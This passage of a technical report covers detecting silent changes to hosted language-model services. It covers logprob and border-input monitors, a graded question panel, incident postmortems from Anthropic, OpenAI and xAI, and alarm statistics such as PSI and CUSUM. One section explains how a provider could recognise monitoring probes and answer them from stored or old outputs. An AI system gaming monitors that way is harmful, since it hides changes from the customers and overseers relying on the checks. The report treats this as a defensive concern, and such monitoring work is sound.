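Many of these rows contain too little data to rank the providers. At the overall rate of 0.86 changes per endpoint-year, Hyperbolic had about a 21% chance of showing no changes. OpenAI's zero is more informative, because at the same rate about six changes would be expected in its 6.9 endpoint-years, and the chance of none would be only 0.3%.

Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 were on open-weight models. Chauvin and colleagues point out that users might expect these models to be more stable because their weights are public. But open-weight models also made up most of the sample. They accounted for about three quarters of the observation time if OpenAI, xAI and Azure served only closed models, as the counts suggest. If both kinds of model had changed at the same rate, about 27 of the 37 changes would then have been on open-weight models. Most of the remaining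 gap arises because no changes were suspected at OpenAI.

### Two conditions for an alarm

Each hour, the researchers compared the latest 24 responses with the 24 before them, using S, the average absolute change in each token's mean logprob. They flagged a change when S met two conditions:

- it was at least 12 standard deviations above its own running mean, with both figures calculated over 100 samples;
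- it was above 1.0.

Either condition alone would have caused needless alarms. Suppose a very steady endpoint has an average S of 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.002. The first condition would flag any value above 0.044, a trivial shift. Suppose instead that a noisy endpoint has an average of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1. It would often exceed 1.0 by chance, but the first condition requires it to reach 2.0.

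A threshold as high as twelve standard deviations makes sense because the study made so many comparisons. Hourly checks over 42.8 endpoint-years come to about 375,000, so a rule with a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 would have produced about 37 alarms even if no service had changed. Neighboring comparisons also share most of their data, so the values of S within one 100-sample stretch are far from independent, and their standard deviation may understate how much S varies over longer periods.

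This caution makes the field rule less sensitive. An S of 1.0 means that the listed tokens' probabilities typically rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7. In the earlier example, where a model swaps the probabilities of "Yes" (0.6) and "No" (0.4), S is only 0.41, so the rule would not flag the change. It would probably also miss a single step of fine-tuning, which the method could detect in the laboratory. The rule is also poor at catching gradual changes. If a provider moved its traffic to a new version evenly over ten days, each day's responses would differ from the previous day's by only about a tenth of the full change.

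The true number of changes could therefore be well above 37. It could also be slightly lower, because two of the alarms were on free endpoints whose paid versions changed as well.

No provider confirmed any specific change. In June and July 2025, the researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Nebius's statement makes it more plausible that some of the alarms were real, but it doesn't verify any of them.

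### Daily checks with border inputs

In their second field study, Chauvin and colleagues used a method that needs only the text of the replies. They searched 93 endpoints for border inputs, which are prompts for which the most likely output tokens are nearly tied, and found at least one on 53 of the endpoints. They then sent up to five of these prompts to each of the 53 endpoints three times a day for 23 days, at temperature 0, and compared each day's replies with 50 reference replies per prompt.

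Three replies per prompt give noisy measurements, so the study counted only persistent changes. The average total variation distance from the reference had to stay below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four more. The distance is 0.5 when one of two previously equally likely tokens is chosen every time.

Eight endpoints met this rule. One change matches an entry in Together AI's changelog, which announced on January 29, 2026, that the company was redirecting requests for Mistral 7B Instruct to Ministral 3 14B, a different model. Two more of the eight endpoints served DeepSeek-V3-0324, at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI redirected requests for that model to DeepSeek-V3.1 on January 23, according to its changelog, and Chauvin and colleagues suggest that the other two providers may have made a similar swap.

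The Mistral match is better evidence than anything in the logprob study, because someone other than the researchers documented the change. But replacing a model with one twice the size is easy to detect. The method's main advantage in the laboratory is that it can detect subtle changes, and the Mistral match doesn't confirm that it can do so on a live service.

Eight changes on 53 endpoints in 23 days come to 2.4 per endpoint-year, almost three times the rate in the logprob study. A change in the first or last four days could not satisfy the rule, so the true difference may be larger. But the two studies covered different endpoints in different months with different thresholds, so the comparison doesn't show that services became less stable.

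Chauvin and colleagues later searched 131 endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers, and found at least one border input on 78% of the endpoints. Two endpoints at Amazon Bedrock could not be tested cheaply because they hid the model's reasoning, including the first token. Border inputs for one provider's copy of a model were more likely than other prompts to work on another provider's copy (an odds ratio of 2.4), but hardly more likely to work on a different model (1.07). A monitor may therefore need new prompts after every major change.

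### The same alarm for a model swap and a new tokenizer

Some of the alarms had different causes. On Chutes, the logprob monitor flagged a version of Llama 3 8B because the names of the returned tokens had changed, although their probabilities had not. Chauvin and colleagues think the cause was a superficial change to the tokenizer, the software that converts text into tokens. Renaming a token produces a large shift in the statistic because it is counted as one token disappearing and another appearing.

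*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, which sends 800 short requests to an endpoint every few hours. It converts the replies into vectors and measures how much farther apart replies from different periods are than replies from the same period. The clearest confirmed case is from December 2025, when Stability Monitor flagged a change at the provider Parasail. Parasail's staff confirmed that a machine had failed and that they had switched to a different hardware supplier.

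Replacing the model, switching hardware or relabeling tokens can each trigger an alarm. Replacing the model might ruin an application, while relabeling tokens would probably affect no one. The size of the statistic doesn't show which has happened, because a tokenizer change can produce a large value and a harmful edit confined to one subject can produce a small one. The customer has to test the service on tasks with known answers to find out whether the change did harm, and usually has to ask the provider what changed.

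Some services also vary too much for "change" to be a useful description. In November 2025, Leshin and colleagues monitored several providers' versions of Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Nearly every new set of replies from DeepInfra triggered an alarm, while Moonshot's own endpoint triggered none. An endpoint that sends requests to several kinds of hardware could trigger frequent alarms even if nobody had updated anything. Stability Monitor uses the latest replies as its new reference after each alarm, so a service that alternates between two groups of servers could trigger it repeatedly.

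Laboratory tests suggest that the method detects real differences. It detected a new model family, a new version, different serving software and 8-bit quantisation at the next hourly check. It needed 18 checks to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. Leshin and colleagues ran these tests on a server they controlled, where background variation was probably smaller than on a busy commercial service.

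### A fixed panel of graded questions

Grading answers measures harm more directly, but it is expensive. Chauvin and colleagues report that a project called DailyBench graded five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

*We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found* (NinjaHawk, 2026) describes LiveNerf, an open-source project that reduces the cost of testing by choosing its questions carefully. The project began on September 24, 2026, about two and a half days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, to test the common complaint that models get worse after launch. NinjaHawk screened 2,336 questions from science, mathematics and general-knowledge tests by asking each one four times. The model got about 97% of them either always right or always wrong. Every day, LiveNerf asks 78 questions that the model sometimes got right, along with 12 control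 questions. Like border inputs, the 78 questions were chosen because a small change in the model is most likely to alter the answers.

| Period | Accuracy | Median output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Days 1–10 | 58.4% | 588 |
| Days 11–20 | 59.2% | 606 |
| Days 21–30 | 57.1% | 594 |

The standard error of each later period's difference from the first was 1.8 points, so neither difference is significant. At the project's 99% confidence threshold, a difference must exceed about 4.6 points to be significant, and a true fall of that size would be detected only half the time. NinjaHawk puts the smallest reliably detectable change at about 6.6 points.

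That is a fall of about five questions out of 78, which could be tiny compared with the full set of 2,336. But the panel leaves out the questions that Opus 5.5 always answered correctly. If an update damaged only a skill that those questions test, the score on the panel wouldn't change.

NinjaHawk also made deliberate changes to see whether LiveNerf would notice them.

| Change | Accuracy (± standard error) | Output tokens |
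|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort from high to medium | −4.2 ± 3.9 points | −26% |
| Reasoning effort from high to low | −8.3 ± 4.5 points | −62% |
| Opus 5 in place of Opus 5.5 | −3.8 ± 6.3 points | about −23% |

None of the accuracy differences reaches the 99% threshold. These trials used fewer answers than the ten-day periods, but they show that accuracy is a weak signal of model changes, since it did not reliably distinguish Opus 5.5 from its predecessor. The number of output tokens changed much more clearly in all three trials. In the daily record, the median number stayed within about 3% of its starting value, which makes a large hidden cut in reasoning effort unlikely. Any customer can log output length without an answer key.

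When NinjaHawk reviewed 80 questions, eight had answer keys that looked wrong and about 30 were ambiguous. Choosing questions that a model answers inconsistently tends to pick out flawed ones. An incorrect key matters less for detecting change than for measuring ability, because the same key applies in every period. But it can reverse the meaning of a result, because the model's score falls if it starts answering such a question correctly more often.

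LiveNerf therefore doesn't support the claim that Opus 5.5 got noticeably worse in its first month, at least on questions like these. It can't rule out a small decline, or changes in long conversations and programming sessions, which the panel doesn't cover.

### Which services still return logprobs

Logprob tracking was possible on only a minority of services in 2025. Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of the OpenRouter endpoints they could reach returned logprobs, including those for every available xAI model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series and many open-weight models. Several leading companies have since stopped offering logprobs on their newer models.

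- **xAI.** According to xAI's *Chat Completions* reference, Grok 4.20 and newer models don't support logprobs. The service silently ignores the request, so a monitor has to check that the numbers are really there.
- **Google.** Dong announced logprobs for Gemini on Google's Vertex AI service in July 2025. In a forum thread titled *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, users reported that requests that had worked until then suddenly returned errors. A reply to J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, described this as intended behavior for the Gemini 3 series. J_Kvt could still get logprobs from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash.
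- **OpenAI.** Unlike GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, three of OpenAI's recent models (GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna) let developers turn reasoning off and request logprobs. Even permitted requests can fail. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users got server errors from several models when they asked for two or more alternatives per token.
- **Anthropic.** Its service accepts requests written for OpenAI's software, but Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page lists logprobs as ignored on input and always empty in the response.

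Open-weight models remain the main exception. For example, Nous Research lists logprobs as a supported option for GLM-5.2, though this doesn't guarantee that the feature works.

Border inputs only partly fill the gap, because they work best at temperatures near zero. Claude 4.7 and later models reject any temperature below 1, and OpenAI tells developers in its GPT-6 guide to remove the temperature setting whenever reasoning is on. Outside customers of the strongest closed models can still compare sampled text, count output tokens and grade answers. xAI also returns a code that is supposed to change when its system configuration does, but customers have to trust xAI to update it. Anthropic's compatibility layer leaves the field for this code empty.

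### Probes that a provider could recognize

Even a service that returns logprobs can make monitoring harder. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own service. The change may have been unrelated to monitoring, but it blocked every one-token probe until the observers adjusted their requests. At the study's prices, the new minimum would raise the yearly cost of hourly checks from $0.14 to about $1.70, which is still cheap.

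A provider that wanted to hide changes could easily recognize an hourly request consisting of the letter "x" and answer it from a stored copy of the old logprobs or send it to an old version of the model. LiveNerf's questions come from public tests, so a provider could recognize those too. Chauvin and colleagues argue that such evasion would risk inconsistencies elsewhere and do more damage to a company's reputation than an undisclosed update. Observers can make evasion harder by varying their prompts and drawing some from their own ordinary traffic. The field studies found no evidence that a provider had done this, but none was designed to look for it.

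A one-token probe can also miss changes that involve no deception. If a provider saves money at busy times by making the model end its replies sooner, the first token may be unchanged. LiveNerf's token counts could reveal the shorter replies, but the hourly logprobs would stay the same.

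## Incident reports: what output monitoring would have seen

Outside observers rarely learn why a service changed, but companies sometimes explain a failure afterward, as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all done. Their published reports give causes and dates but no records of entropy or logprobs, so we can only infer what a monitor would have shown from how each fault worked.

### Three faults at Anthropic in August 2025

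Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults that overlapped in August and September 2025. Anthropic runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs.

The first fault was in routing. From August 5, about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers meant for an upcoming feature, a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of one million tokens. On August 29, a routine load-balancing change misrouted more requests, and the share peaked at 16% in one hour on August 31. The routing was also "sticky", so follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message misrouted.

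The second fault began on August 25, when Anthropic deployed a misconfiguration to its TPU servers that made them occasionally give a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some people who asked questions in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer, and others got code with obvious syntax errors. The fault lasted until August 28 on two Opus models and until September 2 on Sonnet 4.

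The third fault affected how the servers chose a token. To save time, the TPU software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and a compiler bug sometimes made it drop the most probable one. Anthropic had seen the top token disappear at temperature 0 in December 2024 and had added a workaround. In late August 2025 it rewrote the sampling code and removed the workaround, believing that the rewrite had fixed the cause. Removing the workaround exposed the compiler bug. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Haiku 3.5 and suspected that it also affected Opus 3 and Sonnet 4, though the company could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4.

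### Why evaluations missed them

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic did not start investigating until late August. Its normal checks include benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and "canary" releases, in which a small group gets each change first. Anthropic says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a few bad tokens may not change the final answer. The three faults also caused different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read.

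A benchmark could have revealed little about the routing fault. If 1,000 benchmark questions had gone through the same router in early August, about eight would have reached a wrong server. Even if the fault had made the model get all eight wrong, its score would have fallen by 0.8 points, which is less than the standard error of 1.3 points for a model that is 80% accurate.

Some faults also appear only in production. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter on releasing software gradually, warns that even a fully automated process can't detect every defect before the service receives real traffic. The compiler bug, for example, depended on the batch size, which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic now plans to run evaluations continuously on its production systems.

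### Which statistics could have moved

The direction of any shift from the routing fault is hard to predict because Anthropic doesn't say how the wrong servers changed the outputs. If their configuration altered the logits, entropy and logprobs could have risen or fallen. A fixed probe would have shown this only when the router sent it to a wrong server. At a misrouting rate of 0.8%, a probe sent every hour has an 18% chance of reaching a wrong server at least once in a day. Averaging the day's 24 responses would then shrink the shift from a single misrouted response to a twenty-fourth of its size.

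The corrupted probabilities could have raised or lowered entropy. Suppose the model should give two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, for an entropy of 0.33 nats. If the fault gives a stray Thai token a probability of 0.5 and shrinks the others in proportion, entropy rises to 0.86. If the stray token gets 0.99, entropy falls to 0.06. Averaged over many tokens, these changes could partly cancel.

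The logprob of the chosen token could also mislead an operator. A server that wrongly gives the Thai token a probability of 0.99 may log it with a logprob of −0.01, which looks like a confident, ordinary choice. A healthy copy of the model might give the same token a probability of one in a million, or a logprob of −13.8. The operator therefore needs to rescore some replies on different hardware. A cheaper check is to count characters from unexpected scripts, and Anthropic has added tests for these to its deployment process. (Karvonen and colleagues attribute the stray characters to the dropped-token bug, but Anthropic lists them under the separate corruption fault.)

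With the dropped token, the model's probabilities can be correct. If they are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, entropy is 0.80 nats and the maximum probability is 0.7, whatever the sampler does next. If the sampler drops the top token and chooses between the other two in proportion to their probabilities, the average logprob of the chosen token falls from −0.80 to −1.84, and the chosen token never ranks first. An operator who logs only entropy and maximum probability would miss the fault at the step where it happens, though the unlikely choice might affect the probabilities of later tokens.

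Recording the chosen token's rank lets the operator check how often the sampler picks the top token. At temperature 1, a working sampler does so at a rate equal to the average maximum probability, which is 70% in this example. If the bug hits 1% of tokens, the share falls to 69.3%. Detecting that takes about 34,000 tokens, or fewer than 70 replies of 500 tokens each. A change of topic shifts the expected and observed shares equally, so it shouldn't cause a false alarm. Excluding unlikely tokens before sampling raises the expected share slightly, and the operator has to allow for that. The probabilities must also come from before the faulty step. If the server logs them after losing the top token, the remaining two appear as 0.67 and 0.33, and the sampler seems to be working correctly.

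More detailed monitoring of the model's internals doesn't solve this problem. Karvonen and colleagues also developed Activation-DiFR, which compresses a model's internal activations into short fingerprints and can detect 4-bit quantisation from two tokens. But a fingerprint shows only that the activations match the text, not that the sampler chose that text correctly, so a server that kept dropping the best token would pass.

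Their simulated sampling bug, which affected 1% of tokens, also shows the danger of relying on one average. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, with several types of GPU in the honest baseline, the average Token-DiFR score did not detect the bug when the sampler chose at random between the top two tokens. Cross-entropy, which uses the chosen tokens' logprobs, detected it. Token-DiFR worked well again when the researchers gave more weight to rare, large deviations. They recommend running several such detectors in parallel.

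### How healthy requests dilute a fault

Suppose each misrouted request has an entropy one standard deviation above normal, on average. If a share f of all requests goes to the wrong servers, the overall mean rises by f standard deviations. The number of requests needed to detect this is

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / f)² = 7.84 / f²

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level and the 0.84 from an 80% chance of detection. The formula assumes that requests are independent and that the operator already knows the normal mean and standard deviation. The University of British Columbia's online calculator, *Inference for a Mean*, handles this kind of comparison.

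The operator needs about 122,500 requests when the share is 0.8%, but only about 306 when it is 16%. The required number is inversely proportional to the square of the share, so when the share is 20 times larger, the operator needs 1/400 as many requests.

Detection in real traffic would require more requests. If the operator has to estimate the normal mean from an equally large reference sample, each sample must be twice the size, or 245,000 requests at 0.8%. Messages in the same conversation also tend to resemble each other. With ten messages per conversation and a correlation of 0.3 between them, the required sample size rises by a further factor of 3.7.

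The main obstacle is ordinary changes in traffic, not sample size, since a large service can collect that many requests quickly. At 0.8%, the fault moves the overall mean by only 0.008 standard deviations. If 5% of users switched to a topic with an average entropy half a standard deviation higher, the mean would move by 0.025, about three times as much. The mean alone can't distinguish the two, however much data the service collects. A monitor of the overall mean probably wouldn't have given a clear signal until after August 29, when complaints also spiked.

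### Splitting the results by server and hardware

The misrouted requests all went to one group of servers. If Anthropic had compared short requests on those servers with short requests elsewhere, every request in the first set would have been misrouted. With f equal to 1, the formula gives about eight requests. At a misrouting rate of 0.8%, about 1,000 total requests would include eight misrouted ones.

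The table applies the same assumptions to the other shares that Anthropic published. The last column shows how many requests the whole service must receive before about eight reach the wrong servers.

| Share misrouted | Where | Requests needed, overall mean | Requests needed, split by server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | Sonnet 4, worst hour | 306 | 49 |
| 0.8% | Sonnet 4, from August 5 | 122,500 | 980 |
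| 0.18% | Amazon Bedrock, at its peak | 2.4 million | 4,400 |
| 0.0004% | Google's Vertex AI, upper limit | 490 billion | 2 million |

Splitting requires more tests and therefore a stricter threshold. With 100 groups of servers and a Bonferroni correction, the number of requests needed rises from eight to 19, which is still tiny. Both figures are rough because the formula uses a normal approximation, which is less accurate for small samples.

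The operator has to compare similar requests. Long-context servers normally receive long documents, which may have a different average entropy from short questions, so ignoring length might lead the operator to blame the servers for a difference in the inputs. Healthy servers can also differ because of their hardware, since Karvonen and colleagues found small but consistent differences in cross-entropy between types of GPU. Each group therefore needs its own reference window, and the operator should check whether that group has moved relative to the others.

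Splitting results by server group is also wrong for some faults. The compiler bug could occur on any TPU server that used the affected code, but only at certain batch sizes, so a monitor would have needed to split results by chip type and batch size. Probes sent directly to each server would have missed the routing fault, because every server was working as configured. To detect this kind of fault, some probes have to go through the same router as customers' requests.

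*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes OpenAI's investigation into complaints about Codex, its programming agent. The team had seen nothing wrong in its overall product metrics. When it ran evaluations separately on each type of hardware, Codex did slightly worse on some older machines, and an analysis of which users kept using Codex partly supported this finding. OpenAI removed those machines.

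The same investigation found a bug in constrained sampling, which limits the tokens a model can choose so that its output fits a required format. The bug made some answers change language mid-sentence, but it affected less than 0.25% of sessions. If the bug shifted a statistic by one standard deviation in those sessions, detecting the change in the overall mean would take at least 1.25 million sessions. Counting unexpected language changes would reveal the bug much sooner.

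### Three faults in Claude Code

In spring 2026 Anthropic had another series of complaints. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in Claude Code and related products:

- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long thinking sometimes made the program seem frozen. It reversed this on April 7.
- On March 26, it began deleting old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The software should have done this once, but a bug made it repeat the deletion on every later turn, so Claude forgot why it had made earlier choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.
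- On April 16, it added a line to the system prompt limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. It removed the line on April 20.

Anthropic says that its API, which developers use to send requests directly to the models, was unaffected. The developer Simon Willison (2026) also concluded that the models were not at fault. A one-token probe of the API would therefore have missed all three faults. It sends its own prompt and settings, so it doesn't use Claude Code's system prompt or default effort, and it contains no earlier reasoning that could be lost. Testing these requires sending a probe through Claude Code.

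Each fault could have changed different statistics. Lower effort should have reduced output tokens, as it did by 26% in NinjaHawk's trial on a later model. But Anthropic intended to reduce thinking and had told users about the change in a dialog box. Counting tokens could have confirmed the change, but not that users would dislike the result.

The lost reasoning would have been harder to detect because it occurred only in sessions with a long pause. A probe for it would have needed to hold a scripted conversation, wait more than an hour and then continue for several turns. An operator could also have compared sessions with and without a long pause. A rise in cache misses was one likely signal, because the repeated deletions made requests miss the cache of text that the service had already processed. Anthropic thinks these misses are why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.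 The bug had passed code reviews, automated tests and internal use, partly because an unrelated display change hid it in most command-line sessions.

The system prompt line was meant to shorten replies, and it should have done so. Weeks of internal testing found no loss of quality. Anthropic later removed the prompt's lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. If that means three percentage points, say from 70% to 67%, an 80% chance of detecting the drop requires about 3,800 independent answers from each version of the prompt. Testing both versions on the same questions can reduce that number.

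One user who analyzed their own logs reported that Claude's thinking had become about 67% shorter by late February, before the change in default effort. bcherny, a member of the Claude Code team, replied by pointing to an interface change that hid the thinking and kept it out of locally stored transcripts. That change had probably affected the analysis, though a February switch that let the model decide how long to think may also have contributed to the reported drop. An operator should rule out changes in logging before concluding that the model has changed.

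### Unauthorized changes to Grok's prompt

Anthropic made its system prompt change deliberately. In 2025, xAI reported that employees had twice changed the prompt of its chatbot Grok without approval, which counts as tampering. xAI's statements describe only prompt changes, so the weights were presumably unchanged, and every check on them, from a file hash to RADAR's checksums, would have passed.

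The February change added an instruction to Grok's prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). Users discovered it by reading the prompt, which xAI let them see, and xAI then reversed it.

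The second change came on May 14. Grok's account on X began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said that an unauthorized modification had bypassed its review process for prompts and directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, add checks on who could edit them and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

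The May change should have been easy to detect from the text of live replies. Suppose 0.1% of replies normally mention South Africa. Three or more mentions in a batch of 100 would then occur by chance about once in 6,650 batches. If even a tenth of the altered bot's replies raised the subject, a batch would average about ten mentions. An operator can't know in advance which topic to count, but could compare the frequencies of many words with those in a reference window. Average entropy would be a less reliable signal, because a canned message might lower it and an abrupt change of subject might raise it.

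The February change was narrower. If it affected one reply in 1,000 and shifted those replies by one standard deviation, the operator would need 7.8 million replies to detect it in the overall mean. Fixed probes sent through the same bot might have worked better, because a new line in the system prompt comes before every message and can alter the logits even on unrelated subjects. But approved edits would set off the same alarm, so the operator would still have to look up who had changed the prompt.

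An operator can check for prompt changes more directly by comparing a hash of the prompt in use with a stored hash of the last approved version. A third Grok incident shows that it matters where the operator takes the hash. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic replies and praised Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update had brought old instructions back into use for 16 hours. xAI described the update as faulty, not unauthorized, and found the responsible lines through experiments that included removing parts of the instructions.

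Willison noticed that one of those lines was missing from xAI's published prompt history, and he called xAI's manual process for updating it inadequate. A hash of the published file would therefore have matched while Grok was following different instructions. The operator should hash the fully assembled prompt just before it enters the model.

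## Setting alarms and deciding when to investigate

Splitting results by server, chip type and user group makes a fault easier to find, but every split adds tests. An operator who tests 20 statistics once a day, each at the 5% level, will get 20 × 0.05 = 1 false alarm a day on average, even if nothing has changed.

With 20 tests a day, the Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.05/20 = 0.0025. False alarms will then occur on no more than 5% of days, but that can still mean 18 days a year. An operator who wants about one false alarm a year needs to correct for all 7,300 tests in the year, which gives a threshold of 1/7,300, or 0.00014. The last column of the table gives the sample size, relative to the first row, that keeps an 80% chance of detecting a given shift.

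| Threshold for each test | False alarms per year | Relative sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 365 | 1 |
| 0.0025 | 18 | 1.9 |
| 0.00014 | 1 | 2.8 |

Cutting false alarms by a factor of 365 takes less than three times as much data. A busy service can easily collect that much, but a small clinic may have to wait weeks for enough scans.

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) also describes the Šidák correction, which is slightly less strict than Bonferroni but assumes that the statistics are independent. Entropy and maximum probability usually move together, so they are not independent. For 20 tests, the Šidák threshold is 0.00256 instead of 0.0025, so there is little reason to rely on that assumption.

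### What normal traffic looks like

A threshold works only if the reference window contains ordinary variation. Suppose average entropy is 0.50 nats on weekdays and 0.56 at weekends, and varies around each level with a standard deviation of 0.01. A Tuesday average of 0.54 is then four standard deviations above normal for a weekday. If the operator pools all seven days, the mean is 0.517 and the standard deviation is 0.029, so the same Tuesday is less than one standard deviation above the mean. Comparing weekdays with earlier weekdays, and weekends with earlier weekends, keeps the difference between them from hiding such a change.

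The false-alarm rate also depends on the mix of traffic. Leong calibrated a monitor on harmless prompts from one source, and its false-alarm rate was 4.3%. The rate rose to 23.4% on a mixture of harmless prompts that also included creative writing, code and long conversations. Recalibrating on the mixture lowered it to 2.6%.

Related requests also cause false alarms, because treating them as independent makes the standard error look too small. In the earlier example, with ten messages per conversation and a correlation of 0.3 between them, the operator needed 3.7 times as many messages. Ignoring that correlation would underestimate the standard error by a factor of 1.9 and raise a test's false-alarm rate from the intended 5% to about 31%. The simplest remedy is to average the messages in each conversation and treat the average as one observation. Leong suggests sampling at session boundaries,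 but warns that this may not remove all the dependence.

Missing outputs need a separate alarm. When Leong used o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro as safety classifiers with a limit of 16 output tokens, none returned a valid score for any of 100 prompts, because their hidden reasoning used up the limit. If software replaces each empty reply with a default score, the recorded scores will look steady even though the classifier has stopped working.

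### When a significant shift is too small to matter

With a million requests in each period, a difference of 0.003 standard deviations in average entropy is significant at the 5% level, but few operators would want to investigate it. An alarm rule therefore needs thresholds for both the size of the shift and its significance. The logprob study of commercial services used both, requiring a shift of 12 standard deviations and an absolute size of 1.0.

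*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) combines the two thresholds in one test. The test checks whether any class share has moved by more than a limit the operator chose beforehand, rather than whether anything has changed.

The hospital using the pneumonia classifier that normally flags 13.5% of patients might tolerate a change of one percentage point. Among 100,000 patients, the flagged share has a standard error of about 0.11 points. A rise to 13.8% is statistically significant (p = 0.005) but well within the limit. A rise to 15% is 4.5 standard errors beyond the limit, so it should trigger an alarm.

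The alarm limit should depend on the consequences of lost accuracy. One way to choose it is to deliberately damage a copy of the model until its accuracy becomes unacceptable, then measure how much its outputs have changed. This gives only a rough guide, since other kinds of damage may change the outputs differently.

### The population stability index

Banks have long used a rule based only on size. The population stability index (PSI) compares the share of cases in each group during a reference period, pᵢ, with the recent share, qᵢ:

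PSI = Σᵢ (qᵢ − pᵢ) × ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

The groups can be predicted classes or ranges of confidence. If three classes go from 60%, 30% and 10% of inputs to 50%, 30% and 20%, the index is 0.018 + 0 + 0.069 = 0.087.

By custom, a population stability index below 0.10 requires no action, one between 0.10 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and one above 0.25 may mean rebuilding the model. Potgieter and colleagues trace these cut-offs to a 1994 text on credit scoring by Lewis. They note that the cut-offs don't account for random variation between samples or correspond to any defined size of shift. Population shifts matter to banks because, the researchers report, many supervisors require the current population to resemble the one used to build a capital model.

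They simulated how often the index would reach 0.25, starting from groups of equal size. In the shifted case, the true index was 0.10.

| Sample size | No shift, 5 groups | No shift, 10 groups | Shift, 5 groups | Shift, 10 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.3% | 23.6% | 25.4% | 54.6% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.9% | 8.7% | 25.1% |
| 200 | 0% | 0% | 1.3% | 4.3% |
| 500 | 0% | 0% | 0.01% | 0.03% |

With 50 cases in ten groups and no real change, a bank following the rule would still rebuild its model almost a quarter of the time, because chance alone makes the index positive. With no shift and a fixed reference, the index averages about (groups − 1)/(sample size), or 0.18 here.

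Potgieter and colleagues also treat the low rates at 500 cases as a failure to detect the shift. This criticism is slightly misplaced, because the index correctly settles near 0.10 as the sample grows. The problem is the limit of 0.25, which nobody has shown to be the right one.

A statistical threshold would instead fall as the sample grows. For ten groups at the 5% level, it is about 0.34 with 50 cases, 0.034 with 500 and 0.00017 with 100,000. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) likewise reports that the proper critical value falls with sample size and rises with the number of groups.

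The customary limits can also miss serious changes. If a class grows from 1% of inputs to 3%, the index is only 0.022. When the pneumonia classifier's flagged share rose from 13.5% to 22%, the index was 0.05, too low to require action under those limits. One possible explanation for that rise was damage that had lowered the classifier's accuracy from 94.5% to 86%. The operator can still use the index to measure the size of a change, but with limits chosen for the system.

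### Adding up small shifts with CUSUM

Testing each day separately wastes information, since a small shift that lasts two weeks may never be significant on any one day. CUSUM (cumulative sum), which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the evidence. Let zₜ be the number of standard deviations by which the statistic exceeds its normal mean on day t. The running sum starts at zero and changes each day according to

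Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

The alarm goes off when the sum S rises above a limit h. Subtracting k, which is usually half the shift the operator wants to catch, pulls S back toward zero on normal days. This example uses k = 0.5 and h = 4.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | 0.3 | −0.8 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 3.5 | 4.1 |

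The alarm goes off on day 8, although no single day reached 1.96, the usual 5% threshold.

The average time to a false alarm has a standard approximation, due to David Siegmund. For independent, normally distributed values and k = 0.5, it is

2 × (e^b − b − 1), where b = h + 1.166

With h = 4, this gives 338 days. The table compares the average number of days to an alarm for CUSUM and for a rule that tests each day separately and has nearly the same false-alarm rate.

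| Shift in standard deviations | CUSUM, h = 4 | CUSUM, h = 5 | One day above 2.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 338 | 938 | 336 |
| 0.5 | 27 | 38 | 82 |
| 1 | 8.3 | 10.3 | 25 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.7 |

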